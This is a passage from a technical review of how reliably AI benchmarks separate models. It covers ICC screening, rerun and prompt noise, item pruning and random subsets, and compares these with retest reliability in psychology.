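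The astronomy task has the lowest ICC among genuine attempts, 0.069, so an ICC screen would remove it first. The task's specialist model answers 67 percent of the questions correctly, while the general model running the agent answers 97 percent correctly on its own. An agent should therefore ignore the specialist, but 99.8 percent of runs used it, and their average accuracy was 68.5 percent. The configurations barely differed because nearly all of them made this same mistake. The task would still sharply separate these agents from any future agent that avoids that mistake.

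### An ICC of 0.95 from models of very different strength

Compared with these results, the ICC of 0.949 in *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) makes that benchmark look unusually reliable. *DERELAB* tests whether models revise a conclusion when new facts undermine it. A program generates the questions, using invented words so that models can't rely on memory. Sadhu and colleagues tested eight models on two types of reasoning with 20 random seeds, and each seed produced 30 new conversations of each type.

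The questions changed each time, so these were not reruns. The variation between seeds includes both run noise and chance differences in the questions, which makes the coefficient closer to a generalizability coefficient than to a retest ICC. Plain reruns on fixed questions would usually give an even higher value, so 0.949 is more impressive.

But the 16 combinations of model and reasoning type behind this ICC vary widely in average accuracy, from 46.7 percent for a small Gemma model on one type to 93.2 percent for a large Gemma model on the other. Part of this spread, which raises the ICC, arises because one type of reasoning is easier. For the six strongest models on the easier type, which scored between 86.7 and 93.2 percent, the ICC recalculated from the published means and standard deviations is about 0.31. It is lower because these models' scores are much closer together, while the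 noise is almost the same, with a standard deviation of about 3 points.

Sadhu and colleagues conclude that over 94 percent of the variance is shared across seeds, which is true of the full set of models. The figure for the best models alone is closer to the values Wiedmann and colleagues found, and that is the figure someone needs when choosing between two of them.

### Noise in individual questions

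In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) studied how noise is spread over a benchmark's questions by running four small models ten times each on 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. The across-items ICCs were 0.780 for Llama 3, 0.735 for Llama 3.1, 0.894 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.958 for Qwen 3.

A minority of questions produced all of the noise. Llama 3 failed 906 questions in all ten runs and passed 524 in all ten. The remaining 570 had an average within-question variance of about 0.18, not far below the maximum of 0.25. For Qwen 2.5, only 284 questions varied. The share of questions at floor or ceiling in both versions was 52.4 percent for the Llama family and 67.4 percent for the Qwen family.

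The high ICCs mostly reflect questions that a model always passes or always fails. Cacioli calculates that two runs are enough for a reliability of 0.80, and three for 0.90. These figures apply only when one model's pass rates are used to separate easy questions from hard ones.

The study mainly examined how pass rates on individual questions change when a developer releases a new version of a model. It counted a change as reliable if it was larger than 1.96 standard errors. Qwen's accuracy rose by only 2.8 points from one version to the next, but the new version did reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254. The median change among these questions was 0.90, a difference of nine passes in ten runs.

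The method uses the same standard error for every question, so it counts a change of two passes in ten as reliable. That is too lenient for a question a model passes half the time, because chance alone gives the difference in pass rate a standard deviation of 0.22. However, 84 percent of the changes were at least 0.4, which is too large for this to matter.

For these two Qwen models, most of the 560 questions that changed would have a high across-models ICC, since each model repeats its own result and the two models' results differ. A screen that kept these questions would keep many on which the older version does better, because 45 percent of the changes favored it. These opposing differences are a large-scale model-by-item interaction, and they mostly cancel in the total score.

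Questions that separate one pair of models may also be useless for another pair. Across the 431 questions Cacioli could analyze for both families, the change from Llama 3 to 3.1 correlated at only 0.11 with the change from Qwen 2.5 to 3. A designer who chose questions that reliably separated the two Llama models would have learned almost nothing about which ones separate the two Qwen models.

In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model responds consistently to a question and whether conclusions about that question hold for other models. They collected 50 responses from Qwen3-8B to each question in six benchmarks and split each question's responses into separate blocks of up to 25. They measured the difference between two blocks with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when both contain the same mix of outcomes and grows as the mixes become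 less alike.

Two blocks of 20 responses differed more when they came from different questions than when they came from the same question. The gap ranged from 0.065 to 0.285 across the six benchmarks and was clearly above zero in each. Questions therefore have stable response patterns for this model. But differences between questions may still account for only a small share of the variation, and the study did not compute that share.

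The results depended more on which models were tested. Hu and colleagues ordered six models from weakest to strongest and flagged a question when the stronger models did worse on it than the weaker ones by more than chance would explain. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this method flagged 8.9 percent of questions with Qwen3 models, 3.8 percent with Qwen2.5 models and 28.1 percent with a mixed group from other families.

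They also repeated the analysis with less data. Reducing the runs from 20 to 15 left 90 to 98 percent of the decisions about individual questions unchanged. Keeping all 20 runs but only three of the six models, including the weakest and the strongest, left 66 to 95 percent unchanged. The comparison is not quite fair, because removing half of the models is a bigger cut than removing a quarter of the runs. Still, the larger effect of removing models agrees with the calculation in the previous section, in which having only ten models limited the precision of an ICC however many times each model ran.

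### What is hard for one model may be easy for another

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of screening with a single model. In this benchmark, a model watches a hidden program play a game, may write opponents to draw out the program's behavior, and then has to write a program that makes the same moves. The score is the share of the initial difference in behavior that the model eliminates. The benchmark has five games with 15 hidden programs each.

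Rahmani and colleagues ran Gemma 4 31B five times on every program and 11 other models once each. For each game, they computed two ICCs that measure how consistently scores distinguish the hidden programs from one another. The first uses Gemma's five runs as the repeated measurements, so it shows whether the same programs are hard for Gemma every time. The second uses the 12 models as the repeated measurements, so it shows whether the same programs are hard for different models.

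| Game | ICC across Gemma's five runs | ICC across 12 models | Gemma's average score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BattleSnake | 0.81 | 0.32 | 66.4 (54.7 to 78.0) |
| Halite | 0.07 | 0.20 | 63.1 (55.6 to 69.3) |
| Poker | 0.85 | 0.58 | 68.5 (55.5 to 80.4) |
| RoboCode | 0.41 | 0.07 | 33.7 (27.9 to 39.8) |
| RobotRumble | 0.19 | 0.11 | 30.5 (22.3 to 38.6) |

In BattleSnake, Gemma's results gave nearly the same order of difficulty in every run, but other models had a rather different order. Run noise explains part of the gap, since most models ran only once and a noisy result can't agree well with anything. Suppose the other models were as noisy as Gemma. Dividing the second ICC by the first then estimates how much of the lasting variation in difficulty the models share:

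shared part = ICC across models / ICC across reruns of one model

This gives 0.40 for BattleSnake and 0.68 for Poker. Even in these two games, where Gemma was most consistent, about three-fifths and a third of the stable differences between programs, respectively, were specific to the individual model. These estimates are rough because each game had only 15 programs. The formula does not give a usable estimate for Halite, where both ICCs are small and their standard errors are about 0.1. The two values for RobotRumble are too close to tell apart.

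Calibrating a benchmark by rerunning one model can therefore produce very precise measurements that apply only to that model. The data can't show which programs are noisy for which models, because only Gemma ran more than once.

Rahmani and colleagues also conclude from the table that single runs support direct rankings of models in Poker and BattleSnake, while close comparisons in the other games need several runs. The ICCs do not support this conclusion, because they measure how well scores separate hidden programs rather than models. RobotRumble has low ICCs, but its models' average scores range from 5 to 72 percent, the widest spread of any game.

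The intervals in the last column are narrowest for the three games with the lowest ICCs and widest for Poker and BattleSnake. The intervals reflect both the choice of hidden programs and run noise, and the programs differ most in difficulty for Gemma in Poker and BattleSnake. A high ICC across items therefore goes with less precise average scores here, for the same reason as in FRAMES.

### Errors that repeat in every run

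Reruns keep the prompt, the judge and the settings the same, so an ICC counts any error these cause as a lasting difference. Mustahsan and colleagues used o4-mini to judge whether each answer matched the official one. They did not check whether its verdicts were consistent, though they expected them to vary little. Even a fully consistent judge could make the same mistake in all 64 runs.

They also counted an attempt as wrong if it took longer than 120 seconds. With a different limit, a slow agent might have had a different score and a different ICC. When Wiedmann and colleagues raised their own time limit from 5 to 20 minutes, average scores fell for the smallest Qwen model and rose slightly for the largest. Part of the fall came from weak attempts that now had time to finish. For Claude Sonnet 5, which they tested separately, time mattered more than any other feature, including information.

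The order of two questions can change a model's results more than the random variation across 20 seeds. After each new fact, Sadhu and colleagues usually asked models whether the conclusion still held, and then whether the fact had strengthened or weakened it. With this order, Gemma-4-31B recognized 97.0 percent of the cases in which a fact undermined a conclusion it had accepted. With the order reversed, it recognized only 26.4 percent. Reruns with either order alone would have made this ability look stable, but at very different levels.

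Such effects do not always cancel when an evaluator compares two models. The same experiment measured how much better a model handled facts that supported its current conclusion than facts that undermined it. Changing the order of the questions raised this gap from about zero to 26 points for one Gemma model, and from 67 to 82 points for Qwen3-32B. The apparent difference between the models therefore shrank from 68 points to 56.

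Other changes of wording have little effect. In the mathematics study by Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues, a statistical model that included the language of the problem fitted better than one that also included the instruction to reason step by step. Wiedmann and colleagues found that stronger instructions to check the answer hardly changed the score, while a tool for checking it did. An evaluator has to test several versions to know which kind of change matters for a given benchmark.

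Ignoring this source of error makes confidence intervals too narrow, and adding reruns makes the problem worse. Suppose the choice of prompt shifts a model's score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points, and run noise also has a standard deviation of 2 points. An evaluator picks one prompt, runs the model n times and calculates a 95 percent interval from run noise alone. If the aim is to estimate the average score over all reasonable prompts, the true chance that the interval contains it is the chance that a standard normal variable lies within

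±1.96 × √(run variance / n) / √(prompt variance + run variance / n)

| Runs with one prompt | Half-width of interval | True coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 points | 83% |
| 10 | 1.2 points | 45% |
| 100 | 0.4 points | 16% |

Repeating one prompt narrows the interval around that prompt's score, which may be 2 points or more from the average across prompts. Using a different prompt for each of ten runs avoids this problem. The variance of the ten-run average is then (4 + 4) / 10 = 0.8, compared with 4 + 4 / 10 = 4.4 when all ten runs use the same prompt, and the scatter between runs includes the effect of the prompt.

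Varying the prompt between runs changes which items a screen would remove. An item whose result depends on the wording looks steady when the prompt is fixed, but has a high within variance and a low ICC when the prompt varies. The designer then has to decide whether sensitivity to wording is a fault in the item or a weakness of the models that the benchmark should record.

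## Experiments that remove or down-weight noisy items

A direct test of ICC screening would be to run a panel of models several times, drop the items with low across-models ICCs, and check whether the remaining items compare new models better than a random set of the same size. Seven studies resemble this test in some respects, but none selects individual items by their across-models ICC.

Three of the studies shortened benchmarks using other measures of quality. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) dropped whole subtasks with a low signal-to-noise ratio. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh et al., 2024) dropped individual items with low discrimination. *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang et al., 2026) kept about a third of the items in 15 benchmarks, favoring items on which larger models beat smaller ones. Two more studies, *How Reliable is Language Model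 Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) and *HoloCosm* (Lin, Huang et al., 2026), compared carefully chosen subsets with random ones. Haupt et al. and Hardy et al. ranked items without removing any.

| Study | What it selected or ranked | Noise measured | Test on models not used for selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heineman and colleagues | Subtasks, by signal-to-noise ratio | Between checkpoints | None described |
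| Madaan and colleagues | Items, by discrimination | Between training seeds and checkpoints | Yes, the 14 strongest models |
| Qian and colleagues | Items, by how well they separate models | None | Yes, three models |
| Yauney and colleagues | Items that represent the whole benchmark | None | Yes |
| Lin and colleagues | Items that represent the whole benchmark | None | Yes |
| Haupt and colleagues | Items, by noise and two other criteria | Between training seeds | No |
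| Hardy and colleagues | Items, by likelihood of a fault | None | No |

None of them measured the noise between reruns of a finished model.

### Dropping whole subtasks

Before an expensive training run, AI developers can choose between two collections of training text by training a small model on each and picking the collection whose model scores higher. Heineman and colleagues studied the decision accuracy of this method, which is the share of choices that turn out right. A choice is right if large models trained on the same two collections rank in the same order as the small ones. The experiment used 25 collections, or 300 pairs, and used the scores of models with 60 million to 750 million parameters (weights) to predict the order of models with a billion.

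For each benchmark they computed

signal = (highest model score − lowest model score) / mean score of all models

noise = standard deviation of one model's scores at its last few checkpoints / mean of those scores

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

The signal was calculated from the 25 small models of a given size. The noise was calculated from each model's last five checkpoints (copies saved during training), then averaged over the models.

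Across benchmarks, the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.791 with decision accuracy and accounted for about 63 percent of the variation in it. Neither signal nor noise alone tracked decision accuracy. HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, had low noise because scores were steady from one checkpoint to the next, but it also had low signal because the models' scores were close together. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the models were further apart, but one model's score moved over a range of 1.7 points within its last 30 checkpoints.

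Measuring noise between checkpoints requires no extra training. To test whether it could stand in for other kinds of noise, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 more models, varying the random starting values in ten and the order of the training text in the other ten. Benchmarks that were noisy between checkpoints were usually noisy across both sets of models too.

The signal-to-noise ratio resembles a total-score ICC, since both compare the spread between models with the scatter of a single model's scores. The main difference is that the ratio measures the spread by the distance between the best and worst models. If 25 models have normally distributed scores, this distance averages 3.93 standard deviations. The observed scores also contain noise, so if checkpoint noise is the only noise in them, the ratio should be about

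3.93 × √[(between variance + within variance) / within variance] = 3.93 / √(1 − ICC)

An ICC of 0.9 then corresponds to a ratio of 12.4, and an ICC of 0.5 to a ratio of 5.6. An ICC of 0 corresponds to 3.9, so there would appear to be some signal even if all 25 models were equally good. Run noise is counted as a difference between models, as in the ICC bias described earlier, but this ratio doesn't subtract it. The ratio also rises with the number of models, because a larger group has more extreme members. With 100 models, the constant would be 5.0. The conversion is only rough, since some published ratios are below 3.9. The ratio for GSM8K was 1.2 in one comparison, which suggests that the checkpoint noise there was larger than the noise in the final scores.

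Heineman and colleagues then used the ratio as a filter. They ranked the subtasks of two benchmarks, added them one at a time from the highest ratio down, and compared the result with adding them in random order. A subset of 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects had a higher ratio than the full test, and decision accuracy rose by 2.6 percent. If that figure is in percentage points, it amounts to about eight of the 300 pairs. For AutoBencher, a benchmark written by a language model, six subtasks were enough to exceed the full benchmark's ratio, and decision accuracy rose by 5 percent.

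Some of the discarded subjects may have been faulty. An earlier review of MMLU's answer key found 20 subjects with errors in at least 5 percent of their questions, and ten of these were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. Two random sets of 20 subjects out of 57 would share seven on average, and ten or more about 8 percent of the time. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that a low ratio indicates bad questions.

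The gains in decision accuracy may also be partly luck. Heineman and colleagues do not describe testing the chosen subjects on a separate set of models, and they appear to have picked the subset sizes after seeing the results for every size. Decision accuracy also compares small and large models on the same benchmark. If both are scored on the 16 subjects, a high value means that the subset ranks models the same way at both model sizes, but it could still rank them differently from the full test.

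### Dropping single items

Madaan and colleagues had earlier tried to reduce noise by removing individual questions, with less success. They held out the 14 strongest of 70 models, measured each item's discrimination on the other 56, and removed up to 20 percent of the items, starting with the least discriminating. They compared this with removing the same number of items at random.

An item's discrimination among the weaker models often did not predict its discrimination among the stronger ones. Some items did not separate the weaker models, because all of those models failed them, but separated the stronger models well. Others separated the weaker models, but every strong model passed them. The two sets of values agreed better when the researchers split the 70 models at random instead, so the difference in strength was the main cause of the mismatch.

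Removing items slightly reduced the standard error of the held-out models' scores. It also shifted the scores themselves, so that they could overstate what the models can do. These two results are closely connected. For pass/fail items, the standard error Madaan and colleagues used is

standard error = √[accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of items]

This formula has no term for variation across reruns or training seeds. Removing items makes the standard error larger unless accuracy moves far enough away from 50 percent. A model that passes 80 percent of 1,000 items has a standard error of 1.26 points. With 800 items left, the standard error falls below that only if accuracy rises to about 85 percent. The smaller standard error therefore comes from the shift in scores and doesn't show that the remaining items are less noisy.

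Madaan and colleagues' other measure, monotonicity, does respond to noise. It is the rank correlation between a model's scores at successive checkpoints and a steadily rising sequence, so random ups and downs lower it. They trained ten models identically except for the random starting values, and monotonicity on these models improved modestly when they removed items. On the random split of models, where item discrimination carried over better, they still found little or no benefit from pruning, and they advise against using item analysis to reduce variance.

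This negative result is compatible with the gains on MMLU, because the two experiments differed in almost every respect. An MMLU subject contains about 246 questions on average. If they all measure the same ability and each has an ICC of 0.05, the Spearman-Brown formula, with questions in place of runs, gives the subject's total score a reliability of 0.93. That score can therefore show clearly whether the subject separates models. In the experiment with the negative result, each item's discrimination came from 56 pass-or-fail results, which gives a correlation near zero a standard error of about 0.13, or more if related models behave alike. Many items must therefore have looked good or bad by chance.

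The criteria also differed. Discrimination measures how well an item agrees with the rest of the benchmark, and run noise affects it only by weakening that correlation. The signal-to-noise ratio includes a direct estimate of noise but ignores whether a subject ranks the models in the same order as other subjects do. An item's across-models ICC also estimates noise directly, but like discrimination it is computed for a single item. It would therefore have the same sampling error as item discrimination, without the many questions that helped the subject-level filter.

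Madaan and colleagues also tested item discrimination under harder conditions than the subject filter faced, using weak models to choose the items and then scoring strong models on them. The subject filter only had to work for models from the same family of training runs, and it could discard nearly three-quarters of MMLU's subjects. It might have failed the harder test. Item discrimination might have raised decision accuracy, but no one measured that.

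### Keeping the items on which larger models win

Qian and colleagues used a criterion that, unlike the ICC, considers which model scores higher on an item. They ran 11 models from four families and counted an inversion whenever a smaller model passed an item that a larger model of the same family failed. They kept about 35 percent of the items, choosing those with few inversions and large differences between models.

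The rankings from these items had a Kendall correlation of 0.93 with the rankings from the full benchmarks. This correlation is 1 when every pair of models is in the same order and 0 when half the pairs are reversed. Random selections of the same size averaged 0.91, with a standard deviation of 0.04, so the improvement was well within the range of chance. Stability, the agreement between rankings when the researchers repeatedly resample the items, improved more clearly, from 0.59 to 0.69. This measure does not cover agreement across reruns. The main text describes greedy decoding (temperature zero), while an appendix lists a temperature of 0.7, so some of the inversions may have been noise between runs.

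A stricter limit on inversions can improve stability but reduce agreement with the full benchmarks. With no limit, stability was 0.50 and the correlation with the full benchmarks was 0.95. With the strictest limit tested, every resample produced the same ranking, so stability rose to 1.00, but the correlation fell to 0.87. This is partly a result of the method itself, because removing the items on which smaller models win leaves items that consistently rank larger models first, whether or not size is a good guide to ability.

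A fairer check uses three models that played no part in the selection, all of them base models (not trained to follow instructions) from the Qwen2.5 family. On the full benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.2 percent and the 7-billion-parameter model 30.6 percent. On the selected items, they scored 54.4 and 26.5 percent, so the gap grew by 68 percent, from 16.6 to 27.9 points. Keeping only 35 percent of the items raises the standard error by about 69 percent if the noise per item stays the same. The shorter test therefore separated these two models about as precisely as the full one did, whereas a random selection of the same size would be expected to separate them less precisely.

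But this was the more favorable of the two comparisons; in the other, the gap between the 7-billion-parameter model and the 1.5-billion-parameter one shrank from 26.7 to 21.8 points. Three models of such different sizes are also easy to rank, and the items were chosen partly using instruction-trained versions from the same family. The experiment doesn't show whether the selection would help with two new models of similar strength from different companies.

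Choosing items of medium difficulty requires no measure of quality. The stability of these items was only 0.51, but they matched the full benchmarks' rankings equally closely, at 0.93, and separated the models just as widely. This fits the earlier calculation that such items contribute most when comparing two similar models, although a screen for low noise would tend to remove them.

### Changing the scoring instead of the items

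Two of the groups also changed how they scored the items, and often gained more that way. Accuracy measures only whether the model picked the right answer. Heineman and colleagues replaced it with bits per byte, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the length of the text. A small improvement in the model changes this number even when the chosen answer stays the same.

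| Benchmark | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| GSM8K | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Minerva MATH | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| MBPP (programming) | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| Average score over 30 tasks | 77.0% | 83.7% |

These figures are from tests in which models with 150 million parameters were used to predict the ranking of models with 1 billion. Decision accuracy improved on 90 percent of the benchmarks. The gains were largest on mathematics and programming, where small models solve almost nothing and their accuracy is mostly noise. On MMLU, the gain was about as large as that from discarding 41 subjects, without removing any questions.

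Madaan and colleagues reduced the noise in MMLU by changing its format. In the standard version, the model sees four lettered options and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the letters. In the cloze version, the evaluator compares the probabilities of the answer texts. For the ten identically trained models, the cloze version cut the standard deviation between seeds from 0.57 to 0.22 points and raised monotonicity from 0.09 to 0.95. The models still scored near chance in the standard format, so screening items on those scores would have removed questions that worked well in the cloze format.

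Both changes require the probabilities the model assigns to given texts, which users of commercial models often can't obtain. They may also measure a slightly different skill. Llama 3 70B scored 78.7 percent on standard MMLU and 60.6 percent on the cloze version, although scores in the two formats correlated at 0.92 across 70 models. The gains were observed in models early in training, and a strong finished model may gain much less.

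Averaging scores across checkpoints also reduces noise, and it keeps every item. When Heineman and colleagues averaged each model's scores over its last checkpoints, decision accuracy for the 30-task average rose from 68.9 to 71.3 percent for the smallest models, which have 60 million parameters. Decision accuracy changed by less than a point on several individual benchmarks and fell slightly on a few.

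### Items that look steady because models fail them

Haupt and colleagues derived a rule that gives noisy items less weight. Such a rule requires an estimate of each item's noise, which they obtained from eight 410-million-parameter models that differed only in their training seeds, using ten checkpoints of each. For every item, they measured how much the probability of the correct answer varied between seeds at the same checkpoint, then combined the results across checkpoints. They read the probabilities directly instead of sampling answers, so the estimates include no noise from answer sampling.

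The standard deviations ranged from about 0.057 for items near the quiet end (the tenth percentile) to 0.078 in the middle and 0.215 near the noisy end (the ninetieth percentile). But an item can look quiet simply because the models nearly always fail it. A probability can't fall below zero, so when it is already low it has little room to vary. More exactly, a small change in the log-odds changes a probability p by

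change in p ≈ p × (1 − p) × change in log-odds

Suppose a new training seed typically shifts the log-odds of the correct answer by the same amount on two items. If the correct answer's probability is about 0.50 on the first item and 0.14 on the second, its standard deviation across seeds will be about twice as large on the first, and its variance about four times as large. Three sample items near the low-noise end had average probabilities of 0.13, 0.14 and 0.16. Their noise was low at least partly because the models were consistently wrong.

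Pass rate explains only part of an item's noise. A medical question from MMLU and a HellaSwag item about chicken pox scars both had an average probability of 0.19, but their standard deviations were 0.078 and 0.215. After adjustment for pass rate, HellaSwag items still had about three times the noise of MMLU items. Haupt and colleagues suggest that this is because HellaSwag's wrong answers were designed to fool weak models. The right and wrong answers therefore have similar probabilities, and a small change in the model can reverse their order.

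A designer who gave more weight to low-noise items without adjusting for pass rate would therefore favor questions that are too hard for the calibration panel. Those questions would become noisier once stronger models began to pass them some of the time. Adjusting for pass rate would not solve the problem of precision, because the noise rankings of individual items were uncertain even with 80 sets of results. One item ranked 10,101st of 20,206 had a 95 percent interval from 1,029th to 12,391st.

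Haupt and colleagues also excluded the 36 percent of items whose probabilities were too close to 0 or 1 or hardly varied, then ranked the rest. They did not calculate final weights, so nobody has yet tested whether a benchmark weighted this way compares new models better.

### Finding faults without measuring noise

Researchers can also look for faulty items without any reruns. Like Truong and colleagues, Hardy and colleagues expect items that measure the same ability to correlate positively. For each pair of items, they find the rising curve (or step function) that best predicts the results on one item from the results on the other. They record the share of variance it explains, called the isotonic R², and add a plus or minus sign to show the direction of the relationship. An item's score is the average over all its pairs, and a reviewer checks the items with the lowest scores first.

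For pass/fail items the curve has only two points, the success rates on the second item among models that failed the first and among models that passed it. The R² is then the squared correlation between the two items, unless that correlation is negative. In that case the best non-decreasing curve is flat and explains nothing, so the pair counts as zero under the published formula. An item with a wrong answer key still ranks near the bottom of the list, because few other items predict success on it.

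They tested the method on three benchmarks in which earlier reviewers had identified faulty items. They measured success by the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen faulty item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one.

| Method | High-school maths | GSM8K | MMLU (five subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed isotonic R² | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 |
| Average correlation with other items | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.865 |
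| Correlation with the rest of the benchmark | 0.789 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| Item difficulty | 0.670 | 0.746 | 0.761 |

The new method did best on the maths benchmark but nearly tied with ordinary correlations on the other two. It also ranked first on average among dozens of measures across repeated random samples of 50 models and 200 items. Fifty models is still several times as many as a designer could feasibly rerun many times.

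A value of 0.87 is still too low to justify deleting items automatically. In a benchmark with 900 sound items, about 117 would on average look more suspicious than a given faulty one. Hardy and colleagues therefore recommend that people inspect the most suspicious items, repair or remove the faulty ones, and then score the models again. They did not test whether this improves comparisons between models, and they had no rerun data to distinguish noisy items from misleading ones.

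### Random subsets are hard to beat

Any subset of a benchmark will produce some ranking of the models, so a selected subset should be compared with a random one of the same size. Yauney and colleagues made this comparison for methods that choose a few items to represent a whole benchmark. One such method, Anchor Points, groups items on which models behave alike and keeps one item from each group. Another, tinyBenchmarks, groups items using a statistical model of each item's difficulty and discrimination.

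The study chose items using up to 300 models and tested them on others. For each subset, it found the smallest gap in full-benchmark accuracy at which the subset ranked two models correctly at least 80 percent of the time. With ten items from MMLU, this gap was 12.5 points for tinyBenchmarks and 20 points for a random subset. With 500 items, it was 2 points for both. On the three larger benchmarks, random selection was competitive with about 250 items or more. Anchor Points was the best method at very small sizes and the worst at 1,000 items, where nearly half of its groups contained a single item and a few were very large.

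These methods learned from far more models than most designers could run repeatedly, yet they had no advantage once the subset was reasonably large. An ICC screen that removes the noisiest fifth of a benchmark would usually leave many more than 250 items. At that size, a random selection already ranks most pairs of models correctly, except when their scores are close, so a screen can improve on it only a little. Among 32 models with about 8 billion parameters, 21 percent of pairs were within 2 points of each other on MMLU-Pro, too close for most methods to rank reliably even with 1,000 items.

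Very small subsets also make scores less reproducible, even when the items are chosen carefully. Madaan and colleagues scored their ten identically trained models on the 100 items that tinyBenchmarks selects from each of three benchmarks, and the standard deviation between seeds rose sharply (see table). The fourth column, which is not in the paper, gives the standard deviation expected for 100 random items if the seed affects each item independently. This equals the full benchmark's standard deviation multiplied by √(number of items in the full benchmark / 100).

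| Benchmark | Items | All items | Expected for 100 random items | 100 chosen items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 0.80 | 2.7 | 1.80 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.41 | 1.5 | 1.16 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 2.1 | 2.06 |

The chosen items were no noisier than expected for random items, and on two benchmarks they were somewhat less noisy. Precision fell because there were so few of them. A designer who screens out most of a benchmark will also lose precision unless the remaining items are much better than average.

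Lin and colleagues found that random selection can beat more elaborate methods even when it keeps far fewer than 250 items. They studied 15 benchmark configurations that score models on several metrics at once, such as the efficiency and smoothness of a driving system. Each method selected 20 percent of the items using results from only six models, and the researchers tested the selection on the remaining models. The error in the table is the average error in the estimated full-benchmark score, divided by the standard deviation of the models' scores.

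| Method | Error | Rank correlation with full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Five existing methods | 0.41 to 0.55 | 0.79 to 0.87 |
| Random | 0.365 | 0.884 |
| Random, with corrected scores | 0.281 | 0.884 |
| HoloCosm | 0.236 | 0.915 |

All five existing methods did worse than random selection on average. Each chose items to suit one metric, and those items often represented the other metrics badly. Learning from only six models probably hurt the methods too, because items that are hard for a few models may not be hard for others. The reruns in RevengeBench also suggested this.

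HoloCosm, the method Lin and colleagues propose, beat random selection. It starts from random subsets and swaps items in and out as long as this reduces error across all the metrics, while limiting how far the rankings may drift. About two-thirds of its advantage in error came from a separate correction that shifts every model's score by the same amount, based on how hard the chosen items were for the six known models. This shift can't change a ranking, so the improvement in rank correlation came entirely from the choice of items. On three benchmarks with a single metric, however, random selection had a slightly higher rank correlation (0.993 versus 0.988).

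Random selection does well because it introduces no systematic error. Over many random draws, a model's average score on the subset equals its score on the full benchmark. If a designer draws B of N items, the variance of the score around that value is

variance = (1 − B / N) / B × variance of the model's scores across items

If a model passes 70 percent of 500 items, its score on a random 100 of them has a standard deviation of about 4 points. All the models answer the same items, so they share part of this error, and that part cancels when they are compared. Selecting items based on a few known models may reduce the variance, but it can also add a bias that favors some new models over others. Lin and colleagues show that the quality of random subsets varies noticeably from draw to draw.

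Both comparisons treat the score on the full benchmark as correct, which gives random selection an advantage it would not have in a test of ICC screening. If a benchmark contains items with wrong answer keys, a random subset reproduces their effect on the scores, while a subset without those items counts as less accurate. Yauney and colleagues also tested their subsets on a separate half of each benchmark, but those items came from the same source and would have the same kinds of fault. A fair test of screening would need a reference that doesn't depend on the suspect items, such as a repaired version of the benchmark or a separate, carefully checked set of questions on the same skill.

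## Retest screening in psychology, brain imaging and medical imaging

Few AI benchmarks have an independent standard for testing an ICC screen, but other fields sometimes do. Medical researchers can check a number computed from a scan against a biopsy or the patient's later survival, and brain researchers can check one against the person's score on an intelligence test. Researchers in these fields also measure the same people twice and calculate a reliability coefficient for each measure. This coefficient corresponds to an item's across-models ICC.

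| Field | Item | Model | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental psychology | A laboratory task | A person | A testing session |
| Personality questionnaires | A question | A person | One completion of the questionnaire |
| Brain imaging | A connection between two regions | A person | A scan |
| Medical imaging | A number computed from the image | A patient | A scan |

### Dependable effects with low ICCs

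In the Stroop task, people name the ink color of a printed word. They are slower when the word names a different color, such as "red" in blue ink. Every laboratory in one large replication project found this effect. But Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) showed in *The reliability paradox* that the Stroop task and others like it often measure differences between people poorly.

Two groups of 50 and 62 students did four well-known tasks, and a third group of 42 did three others. Each student attended two sessions three weeks apart, at the same time of day, and did at least 600 trials of each task per session. The ICCs are of form (2,1).

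| Task | Score | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Go/no-go | Responses to a letter that people should ignore | 0.76 and 0.76 |
| Posner cueing | Time lost after a misleading cue | 0.70 |
| Stroop | Time lost when word and color conflict | 0.60 and 0.66 |
| Flanker | Time lost when nearby arrows point the wrong way | 0.40 and 0.57 |
| Stop-signal | Time needed to cancel a response | 0.36 and 0.49 |
| SNARC | Time lost when the responding hand doesn't match the size of a number | 0.22 |
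| Navon | Extra time to identify small letters instead of the large letter they form | 0 |

The Navon effect had an ICC of zero even though it was highly robust and about the same size in both sessions.

The flanker results from the first group show how this can happen. The difference score is a person's average response time when the arrows conflict minus their average when the arrows agree. Response times when the arrows agreed had an ICC of 0.74 and a run error with a standard deviation of 24 milliseconds. The difference score had a smaller error, 15 milliseconds, but an ICC of only 0.40. If we ignore shifts that affected everyone between sessions, these figures imply a between variance of about 1,640 for those response times and 150 for the difference score. People who are slow in one condition are usually slow in the other, so subtraction removes most of the differences between them.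 Here it cut the between variance by a factor of 11 but the within variance by a factor of only 2.6.

Suppose the average time lost is 60 milliseconds. The difference scores have a standard deviation of √(150 + 225), or about 19 milliseconds, so a score of zero would be three standard deviations below the average. Nearly everyone would show the effect, and any reasonably sized study would find it, yet 60 percent of the variance in scores would be noise. Experimenters want people to respond alike because differences between people make an average effect harder to detect, but those differences are the numerator of the ICC. Hedge and colleagues suggest that psychologists have favored tasks that make people behave alike.

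A benchmark can also have a low ICC because the models hardly differ on what it measures. Suppose irrelevant details in maths problems lowered every model's score by about ten points. A test of that drop would have a low ICC, and a screen would reject it even though it reveals a weakness that all the models share.

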